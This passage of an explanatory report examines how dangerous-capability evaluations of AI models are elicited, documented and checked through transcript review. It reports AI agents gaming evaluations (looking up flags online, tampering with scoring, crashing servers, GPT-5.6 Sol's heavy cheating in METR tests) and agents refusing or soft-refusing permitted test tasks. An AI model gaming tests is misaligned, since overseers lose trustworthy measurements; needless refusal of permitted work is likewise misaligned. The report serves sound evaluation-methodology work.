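| Fine-tuning | Not among the listed techniques | No advice | Suggested for capabilities of concern | Given as an example |
| Run-time computation | Several candidate answers, or several copies of the model | Report reasoning effort and set it to suit the objective | Match what attackers could use | Adapt it to the test, with enough for long and repeated runs |
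| Development and test split | Keep test data out of development | Three separate sets, with suggested sizes | Check that training data didn't include test data | Given as an example of sound method |
| Transcript review | Find and fix egregious failures | Read failed and unusual runs, with software to help | Sort failures by how fixable they are | Inspect results for bugs and refusals |
| Stopping rule | Exhaust promising prompting techniques | None | Reach the level of relevant attackers | Reach the state of the art and at least match misuse actors |
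| Reporting | Shared internal format, including negative results | Record every change and discarded setting | Discuss limitations such as underelicitation | Report to the AI Office, with limited publication |

METR's stopping rule is the most specific, and at least lets a reviewer check whether evaluators have addressed the five biggest causes of failure. The EU code and the Forum define sufficient effort by what other people could achieve, so a reviewer needs to know a lot about attackers and current research to apply either standard.

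The network gives more practical detail than the EU code, such as how to divide the questions and label the logs, but the code sets a higher standard for the result. An evaluator could sensibly use the network's methods to keep records and the code's standard to decide whether the elicitation was good enough.

All four mostly concern one model at a time. The Forum points out that an attacker might use one model to generate ideas and another to work out the details, and so overcome an obstacle that neither model could overcome alone. Even good elicitation wouldn't reveal this if each model were tested separately.

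### What a reviewer can conclude

Following guidelines is evidence about the evaluator's process, and it is mainly useful for ruling out mistakes that other people have already made. For example, AISI's published summary includes both of the basic techniques that Anthropic found missing from some of its evaluations in 2024, so a reviewer could have used it to spot the omissions without special insight into the model's capabilities.

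Suppose that 30 out of 100 evaluations seriously underelicit their models. In 20 of them, the team made a mistake that a guideline covers, and in the other 10, nobody on the team thought of a better method. If a reviewer uses the guidelines to reject those 20, 80 evaluations remain, and 10 of them still seriously underelicit. The review lowers the chance of serious underelicitation from 30% to 12.5%.

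If half of the 20 faulty evaluations satisfy the guideline on paper, the reviewer rejects only 10. Of the 90 that remain, 20 underelicit, so the chance that a remaining evaluation underelicits falls only to about 22%. Most of a guideline's benefit therefore depends on whether someone checks the work itself and not just its documentation.

A team can easily satisfy a guideline without eliciting a model's capabilities well. It could log 200 prompts that differ by a few words, or fine-tune the model on a handful of poor demonstrations. Under the EU code, a signatory could write a risk scenario with a weak attacker and then elicit the model only as well as that attacker could. The general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation ought to prevent this, but it is harder to enforce than a requirement for, say, ten million tokens per run.

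Following a guideline honestly and thoroughly doesn't show how well the elicitation worked. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Effectiveness depends on the model and the task, so a guideline written in advance can't establish it. Better evidence would come from trying the same procedure on a model whose abilities are already known, or from asking another team to get a higher score from the same model.

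Guidelines also go out of date. Before late 2025, a budget of a few million tokens would have been reasonable for many cyber tests, but it now cuts off some attempts that would have succeeded. The Forum suggests leaving a buffer for future improvements, or treating results as valid for a limited time. A developer that claims to have followed a guideline should therefore state which version it followed and when it ran its tests.

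A rule that sets a specific number is easy to check but soon out of date. The EU code avoids some of this problem by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, a standard that changes as research advances. But applying that standard takes an expert, and a developer and a reviewer can disagree about what the state of the art was on the day of the test.

Common guidelines are still worth having. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' cyber results are hard to compare because their elicitation methods aren't standardised. If one company reports 40% and another 60%, the difference may come from the models or from the scaffolds. Common practices would make it easier to tell which, but evaluators would also need to run a test adapted to each model when the aim is to show that it lacks a capability.

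An external standard is also harder for a developer to change. Anthropic could drop its written requirement on elicitation, but no single signatory can rewrite Appendix 3.2. Without such a standard, a reviewer who finds the testing weak may have to prove it by getting a better result, which takes access to the model and perhaps weeks of work.

A reviewer who has a guideline can ask for the test settings and compare them with the developer's product. If the product has a feature that the test lacked and that might plausibly help, the reviewer has grounds to reject the claim that the model lacks the capability until the developer repeats the test with it. If the settings match, the reviewer has one less reason to doubt the claim but still has to look for others.

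## What should be documented, and what do developers publish?

A reviewer can compare a test's settings with a product's settings only if the developer recorded them. The statement "We used custom scaffolding and fine-tuning" doesn't show how much work was done, since it could describe two months or one afternoon. A useful record lets a reader rule out the ordinary explanations for a low score.

| What the developer records | What a reader may be able to rule out |
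|---|---|
| Exact model version | The score came from an earlier, weaker snapshot of the model |
| Active safeguards and number of refusals | The model could do the task but declined |
| Prompts | The instructions were cut off, ambiguous or unsuited to the model |
| Tools and scaffold | The agent lacked something that ordinary customers have |
| Token and time budgets | Runs ended while the model was still making progress |
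| Number of attempts and how they were combined | An average hid occasional successes |
| Fine-tuning data and method | The training was too slight, or taught an unsuitable approach |
| What the team tried and discarded | Nobody tried an obvious technique, or the team left out a better result |
| Why the team stopped | It ran out of time while scores were still rising |

A reader needs most of these details together. In GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 test, for example, the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. Only a description of the scaffold would have revealed this fault, however large the token budget was.

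The last two rows are the easiest to leave out because they concern work that led nowhere or never happened. But if a report gives only the final prompt, a reader can't tell whether it was the best of 200 or the only one anyone wrote. And if the report doesn't explain why the work stopped, a reader can't tell whether it stopped because scores hadn't moved in three rounds of changes, which is a much better reason than an approaching launch date.

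### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. Three of the criteria concern elicitation:

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
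|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the released model wasn't tested, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
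| Elicitation methods | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, with examples if possible; the fine-tuning dataset; limits on time or tokens; sampling settings |

A report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for providing all the minimum information but not enough of the rest, and 0 otherwise. Graders score most criteria separately for each test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so a high total can't make up for a zero on elicitation methods. Someone checking an inability argument should look at the elicitation score first.

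On the version criterion, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both a helpful-only model and the version with safeguards. Refusals can hide a model's ability, but they point out that the training that removes refusals can also make a model worse. In two chemical and biological tests of one OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

Under one criterion outside the elicitation group, developers should also report ablations, which are runs with one or more conditions changed, such as the tools or the safeguards, or state that they did none. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, more resources and the best of five answers. Another invented example treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. By that threshold, the standard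 result would support an inability argument and the best result would not, so readers need to see both.

Developers should also predict how much improvements in elicitation might raise performance over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights. This prediction is relevant to Clymer and colleagues' premise that a model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use.

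STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. A developer that used one prompt, no tools and one attempt could get full marks for elicitation by describing this accurately. The marks would still be useful, because a reader could see how weak the test was and reject the conclusion.

The same goes for the standard's own sample answers. One describes a fictional team of six researchers who worked for eight weeks and gave the model up to 16,384 tokens per response. The staffing is impressive, but a reader who knew how much McFadyen and colleagues raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam with a far larger token budget could reasonably ask for longer runs.

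The three elicitation criteria don't require a developer to explain why it stopped eliciting or to list everything that failed. Reporting ablations provides some of this information, but a team could report three variations and omit an approach it abandoned halfway through.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet its criteria.

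For most tests, two analysts independently compared the report with the criteria, and a group of three settled their disagreements. They then sent the results to the companies for comment. The three had also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Documentation also varied within OpenAI's report, which met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

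The detailed account of elicitation methods was one of seven criteria, out of 23, that no report met even partially. No report therefore gave the whole minimum for any test. The reports contained some basic information on elicitation, but not enough for a reader to list all the prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolding used for any of the benchmarks.

A single test setting can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have hit a ceiling. OpenAI named the format it used, but readers would also have needed to know that a harder one existed and might show a difference between the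 two models.

Three reports from a few months of 2025 can't represent the whole industry. The analysts also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Eight developers and five blanks

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation requirements in the EU's code of practice. It found at least one elicitation method in three developers' disclosures and marked the other five "Not Mentioned".

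| Developer and model | Elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after studying failures, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompting, helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompting, repeated attempts, run-time budgets |
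| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

Some of the disclosures were quite specific. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that it used two budgets for its tests of machine-learning research, 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each totaling about 32 hours. OpenAI listed scaffolding, prompting and helpful-only versions but didn't specify which evaluations used each.

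Gemini 2.5 Pro looks much better here than in the STREAM comparison because the Future of Life Institute looked for methods in any kind of test, including cyber tests, whereas STREAM requires developers to list them for each chemical and biological benchmark. A developer can therefore mention many techniques without making clear how it tested for a particular risk.

The developers with the five blanks may have done elicitation without publishing it. Suppose that half of all developers make a serious effort at elicitation, and that 70% of these mention a method in their reports, compared with 10% of the others. If a report mentions no method, the probability that its developer made a serious effort falls from 50% to 25%. The omission is then a reason for doubt, but it doesn't rule out a serious effort.

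An inability argument fails in either case, because the developer has to supply the evidence. This matters more for models with public weights, such as Llama 4 and R1, because their developers can't withdraw them.

### What recent system cards disclose

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Astra as "High" for biological and chemical risk, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI also says Astra doesn't need to be treated as "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. Only the claim about "Critical" is an inability claim.

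OpenAI says in its general statement on elicitation that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It also acknowledges that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. But "where relevant" doesn't on its own show which methods were used in which tests, which was also the problem with GPT-5's card.

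The card is much more informative about refusals. Astra is trained to decline some questions about biology, so OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success. Three of the four tests for the "High" threshold came out as follows:

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Score as measured | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
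| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, so Astra got about 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it could do equally well on the questions it declined, it would still be above the threshold, though those questions may be harder. If OpenAI had published only the measured score, Astra would have appeared to be well below the threshold.

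On the protocol test, counting refusals as successes adds only four points and leaves Astra below the threshold. This rules out refusals as the reason for the result, but readers still need the prompts and budgets to rule out other explanations. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", which is true only with respect to refusals, because a better scaffold could raise the score further.

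For the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of them. An expert trying to design something new would probably combine the model with specialist software and months of trial and error, so the tools, budget and number of attempts matter more for this claim than for the one about novices.

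The Astra card improves on the o3 report in at least one respect. It reports that the virology test used SecureBio's preferred, harder format, and it gives the scores of human experts. OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the card. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, it corrected Astra's HealthBench results because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. HealthBench isn't a test of dangerous capabilities, but the correction shows that a published score can depend on a faulty setting that no outsider has noticed.

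Anthropic has handled refusals differently. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports testing whether a helpful-only version could run an influence campaign, a covert effort to sway opinion, without human direction. This version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained model refused. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the equivalent evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September.

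For long agent tasks, a helpful-only version of the model works better than OpenAI's adjustment, which counts refusals as successes. If an agent refuses at the first step of a 50-step task, the adjustment credits it with 49 steps it never attempted. However, the adjustment measures the released model and avoids any damage from extra training.

Anthropic has also disclosed at least one check on its own results. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

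### Academic papers leave out basic settings too

*Frontier Lag* examined how researchers outside the AI companies describe their tests. It began with 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts, which are all that many people read, the figure was 2.2%. Only 18.4% of full-text papers stated when the researchers ran the test. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

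The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose newer models. But the 10.45-point figure includes papers whose test dates the audit had to estimate, so it is better evidence that the tested models were behind than of how far behind they were.

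Small omissions can add up. In one of the audit's illustrations, nine aspects of a test each retain 95% of what the best available setup would achieve. If their effects multiply independently, 63% remains overall. According to the audit, independence is a simplification because, for example, a good scaffold may partly make up for a weaker model.

The audit didn't rerun any tests, so it doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion. The models might have failed with a better setup too. But before citing a paper as evidence that current models can't do something, a developer or regulator should check which model the researchers used and how they ran it.

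The audit proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and suggests that journals enforce it and funders make it a condition of grants. Journals are well placed to do this because an editor can refuse a paper until it reports the settings, but nobody has the same power over a company's system card before publication.

### Reasons for keeping details private

Academics could easily fix many of these omissions, since facts such as whether reasoning was switched on are not sensitive. Companies testing whether models could help with biological weapons have better reasons to withhold details. A description of how testers got the most out of a model could help an attacker do the same, and it could also be commercially valuable.

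The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about an evaluation into three levels, according to who should see it. The public should see the research question, the general method, the main findings and, where safe, the models tested and examples of the tasks. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should stay with the developer and the few others who need them, such as relevant government agencies.

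Elicitation techniques, which the Forum calls "model enhancements", belong to the middle level. Many of the experts consulted wanted these techniques to be public instead, but there wasn't enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish general principles, such as the use of tools, or an estimate of the hours spent. Developers can easily publish such an estimate safely, but readers can learn little from it about the quality of the elicitation.

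The Forum also reports an argument that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because the details are less dangerous if the claim is true, and outsiders have a greater need for them, to check the claim.

This argument is mostly convincing, but attackers can reuse elicitation techniques, and a technique that brings one model close to a threshold may take the next model over it. A developer could reasonably publish its budgets, number of attempts and types of tool while keeping the most effective prompts private.

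Developers can still give reviewers details that are too sensitive to publish. Under STREAM, a developer doesn't lose marks for omitting such details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that the outside body confirm publicly that the elicitation followed best practice. A statement that the developer shared its methods with an outside expert doesn't show that the expert read them or thought they were good.

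The Frontier Model Forum's tiers could prevent some reviewers from assessing fine-tuning data. STREAM asks developers to describe the dataset they used, and Goemans and colleagues' argument from fine-tuning depends on the quality of the demonstrations. But the Forum puts the specific training data behind a model's improved biology results in its most private tier. A trusted academic reviewer might therefore learn that the developer fine-tuned the model but be unable to judge whether the training was good.

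### Writing the plan down first

Even a complete record may not show which decisions came before the results if the developer writes it afterwards. Pre-registration means filing a dated plan before the test begins. Medical regulators commonly require this for clinical trials, where companies had often hidden or played down unfavourable findings.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar procedure for AI. Evaluators first set their goals, then design the evaluation and write a project plan, and register all three before running anything. They can change the plan later but must document and justify the changes. Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers say very little in recent system cards about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others that they didn't report.

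Suppose a developer tests a model with six scaffolds and gets scores of 31%, 38%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 58%, against a threshold of 50%. The average, 45%, is below the threshold, but the highest score is above it. The developer could accurately report either figure and give a respectable reason for choosing it. If its registered plan had said that the highest score would count, it couldn't quietly switch to the average.

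Elicitation is partly exploratory, so nobody can register every prompt in advance. A workable plan would let the team experiment freely on the development set, then require it to record the final setup before opening the test set. The plan could specify in advance the attacker being modelled, the minimum budget, the number of attempts, how to treat refusals and when to stop. It would also show when the evaluator in METR's procedure chose how to treat tradeoffs.

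The developer should also state in the plan what result would change its mind. STREAM includes this as a criterion, and none of the three reports from spring 2025 met it, although OpenAI already set some indicative thresholds internally. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests registering an indicative, non-binding set of results that would signal a higher risk. The developer could file a sensitive plan with a government institute instead of publishing it.

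Changes to an evaluation plan deserve more suspicion when they lower the score, because a lower score makes it easier to argue that the model lacks the capability. If the team cuts the token budget or decides that certain successes don't count, the score will fall, and readers should expect a detailed explanation. Readers have little reason to object if the team fixes a bug partway through, since that will probably raise the score.

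Pre-registration doesn't fix a weak plan. A developer could register a token budget too small for a cyber agent to complete longer attacks, follow the plan exactly, and miss those attacks. But a reviewer who sees the plan before testing can object while the budget can still be increased.

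## What can a review of run transcripts reveal?

Transcripts show what happened in each run, whereas a registered plan shows only what the testers meant to do and a pass rate shows only how often the agent succeeded. For example, three agents could each find the flag in 20 runs out of 100. The first makes a serious attempt in every run but keeps getting stuck on the cryptography. The second refuses to start 60 of its runs. The third finds 5 flags by hacking and looks up the other 15 online. Only the first agent's 20% score reveals much about the limits of the model.

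A reader of the transcripts can look for several faults like these:

| Fault | What it looks like in a transcript | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent apologises and takes no action | Too low |
| Broken tool | The same command keeps failing with "command not found" | Too low |
| Early stopping | The agent declares the task impossible, or asks an absent user for help | Too low |
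| Unused budget | The run ends with most of its tokens left, or the agent spends them on talk | Too low |
| Misread or conflicting instructions | The agent attacks the wrong machine, or gives the right answer in the wrong format | Too low |
| Cheating | The agent finds the answer online or tampers with the scoring | Too high |

### AISI's study of its own transcripts

AISI searched for such faults in its own cyber tests and published the results in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*. The 6,390 transcripts came from nine models, which each attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, and AISI anonymised them as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each of the two developers. Each run ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

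The pass rates looked reasonable. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of them at least once. Staff then read some failed runs from ten of the tasks, noted any signs of a bug or weak elicitation, and used software to check how common each sign was.

The worst problem was model B4's repeated refusals. About 30% of its transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. B4 usually entered its refusal repeatedly into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks the model hadn't attempted.

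How much this matters depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused a random 30% of its attempts, the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task would be less than one in 100,000, and the share of tasks it solved at least once would barely have dropped. If it refused the same tasks every time, it never made a real attempt at about 21 of the 71 tasks. AISI's data suggest something closer to the second case. In seven of ten sampled attempts at tasks that no model solved, B4 ran almost no commands.

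Other models gave up less obviously. A1, B2 and B3 tried a task for a while, then declared it impossible, gave instructions to the user or summarised their progress, while the scaffold kept prompting them to continue. AISI calls this a soft refusal. For B1, B2 and B3, fewer than 75% of messages contained a tool call, compared with nearly 100% for an agent that follows the scaffold's instructions, so these models were using up their token budgets without doing much hacking.

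The transcripts also showed that A3 and A4 hardly reasoned at all, even though AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model. A report that listed only the setting would have been accurate but misleading about the test.

A keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts. AISI also had GPT-4.1 check individual messages from a sample of 20 tasks for signs of refusal or giving up, but this scan found almost nothing wrong with B5. Scanning 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 transcripts at that price would cost up to about £2,100 per statement.

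AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so the study doesn't show how many more tasks the models could have solved, though it suggests that B4 might have done much better.

### The seven steps of log analysis

In February 2026, researchers from AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other organisations published a standard procedure for reviewing run transcripts, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They illustrate it with a search for refusals on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

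1. **Define the purpose.** The team wanted to know whether it could trust its Cybench results. It also wrote down the token limit, tools, prompts and scoring rules, because a transcript is hard to interpret without them.
2. **Prepare a database.** The team put the transcripts in a common format and removed incomplete runs. In a check on elicitation, someone should look at the removed runs too, since a crash is one of the faults to look for.
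3. **Explore.** People read some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. Useful ones to pick include runs that hit a limit, and runs in which a model failed an easy task after solving harder ones. Here, readers noticed agents calling some steps "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. **Refine the question.** "Why did the agent fail?" became "Did it fail because it refused?", which a reader can answer for each run.
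5. **Develop a scanner.** A scanner is any automated check, and here it was an AI model with written instructions. It had to sort each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal. An early version sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it.
6. **Validate the scanner.** The team compared its answers with a person's.
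7. **Use the results.** The team could count refusals by model, test whether they predicted failure, or rerun the affected tasks.

The sixth step largely determines how far the rest can be trusted. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing a validation set that covers every category, including runs that the scanner did not flag, so that the team can find what it missed. People then label these runs, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for a simple fact, such as whether a command ran, but questions of judgement need several people, and the team should measure how often they agree.

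Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that are correct, and sensitivity (or recall) is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If a scanner flags 50 runs as refusals, 40 of them correctly, and misses 10 other refusals, its precision, sensitivity and F1 score are all 0.8. Sensitivity matters more than precision in a check on elicitation, because a missed refusal stays in the results as evidence that the model can't do the task, whereas a person can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes.

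On 400 samples, the Cybench scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from other runs, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. These scores warrant a little scepticism. A single researcher did the labelling, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. The team also used the validation results to rewrite its definition of an indirect refusal, then checked the new version against the same validation set. Evaluators make the same mistake when they tune an agent on their test questions, and in both cases a fresh set of labelled runs would fix it.

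### How well do AI readers spot other faults?

Refusals are unusually easy to recognise. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) looked for four problems that are harder to recognise: broken tools, leaked answers, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They wrote scanners for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped changing them, and then compared the scanners' flags with human judgements on separate transcripts.

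The table gives the share of real flaws that each reader caught. The last column gives the calculated share that the pair would catch if their misses were independent.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either reader | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable task | 93% | 44% | 93% | 96% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 17% | 78% | 78% |
| Leaked answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 83% |
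| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 59% |

These figures are rough because there were few real flaws. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools runs from 0% to 46%. It still seems safe to conclude that a scanner's success with one kind of fault is a poor predictor of its success with another.

Broken tools are probably hard to spot because commands often fail even in successful runs, and the reader has to know which failures the designers intended. One benchmark in the study leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them. A scanner without this information reported a fault.

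Accepting a flag from either reader catches more faults but produces many false alarms. Judging by the published figures, only about one in seven flags for broken tools was correct. People therefore have to check the flags, though this is much less work than reading every transcript.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that AI readers had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had passed, and often misclassified the intended solution as a shortcut. Giving the readers the official score and a write-up of the solution helped. CAISI also recommends starting with "overzealous" readers that flag too much, then narrowing their instructions. CAISI's final system, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), has three different models read each transcript and averages their confidence ratings on a scale from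 1 to 10.

### How many transcripts are enough?

Imagine that an agent succeeds in 100 runs out of 1,000. A reviewer picks 60 of the 900 failures at random, reads them, and finds no spurious failures. If a share p of all the failures were spurious, the chance of picking 60 without one would be (1 − p)^60. At p = 5%, that chance is just under 5%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. For n clean transcripts, the upper bound is:

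p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n, so 300 clean transcripts would bring the bound down to about 1%.

Whether a 5% bound is good enough depends on how close the score is to the threshold. In this example, 5% of the failures is 45 runs. If all of them should have been successes, the agent's true score is 14.5%, not 10%. With the 1% bound, the true score is at most 10.9%. If the threshold were 12%, reviewing 300 transcripts would be enough to rule out that spurious failures had kept the agent below it, but reviewing 60 would not.

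The calculation also assumes that the reader would notice every spurious failure. If the reader catches only a share s of them, the chance of finding none is (1 − s × p)^n, and the bound rises:

| Clean transcripts | Reader catches all | Catches 80% | Catches 50% | Catches 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 29% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |

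Mohl and colleagues assumed that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they therefore asked for about 75 transcripts read by people or 120 read by a scanner. With a scanner as poor as Sonnet 4.6 was at detecting broken tools, even 300 transcripts with no detected flaws wouldn't be enough.

A reviewer who reads only the shortest runs, or only those the developer hands over, can't calculate a bound for the rest. Choosing at random isn't quite enough either, because failures on the same task often share a cause. If the 60 transcripts are ten attempts at each of six tasks, and a broken tool would spoil every attempt at a task, the reviewer has in effect checked only six tasks, and the upper bound on the share of spoiled tasks is about 39%. It's better to read one attempt at each of 60 tasks.

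A random sample of transcripts lets a reviewer estimate how common a fault is, but it can easily miss rare faults. Hamin and Edelman report that successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs on Cybench. At a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 60 logs would include no such case about 84% of the time. A reviewer therefore also needs to search specifically through runs that look odd, such as successes after very few steps.

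### Reviews can raise or lower a score

Transcript reviews can reveal faulty tasks, and removing those tasks usually raises the score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined runs by 13 models on the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Sometimes the official answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. When the flawed tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

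Those two averages imply that agents passed the flawed tasks on all five attempts only 1.6% of the time, so half of the benchmark measured almost nothing. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. But they checked each task by hand, and later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems.

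Finding a fault in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents on three benchmarks met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. But on two of those benchmarks, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how often a fault appears in failures and in successes. Rerunning the task with the fault fixed would give better evidence of whether it caused the failure.

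The way a report counts refusals can change the score too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, reports the refusal rate for Cybench separately but counts refused runs as failures in the pass rate. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and refuses 30, its pass rate is 20%, but its success rate in the runs it attempted is 29%. Readers can calculate the second figure only because the study publishes the refusals. The study's agents also stopped at the first refusal the software detected, so a model that would have continued after a reminder was not given one.

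Reviews that find cheating usually lower the score. Hamin and Edelman found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs on its own version of CVE-Bench. The task was to exploit a particular vulnerability, but these agents had crashed the server instead.

Reading transcripts can greatly change an evaluation's result. Automatic scores alone would have put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at over 270 hours, but METR got 11.3 hours by counting the cheating runs found in the transcripts as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

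The lower figure isn't necessarily right, however, because a run in which the model takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could do the task properly. Counting the run as a failure is cautious if a company wants to promote its model, but not if it wants to argue that the model lacks an ability. Excluding these runs gave an estimate of about 71 hours, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might produce more usable runs.

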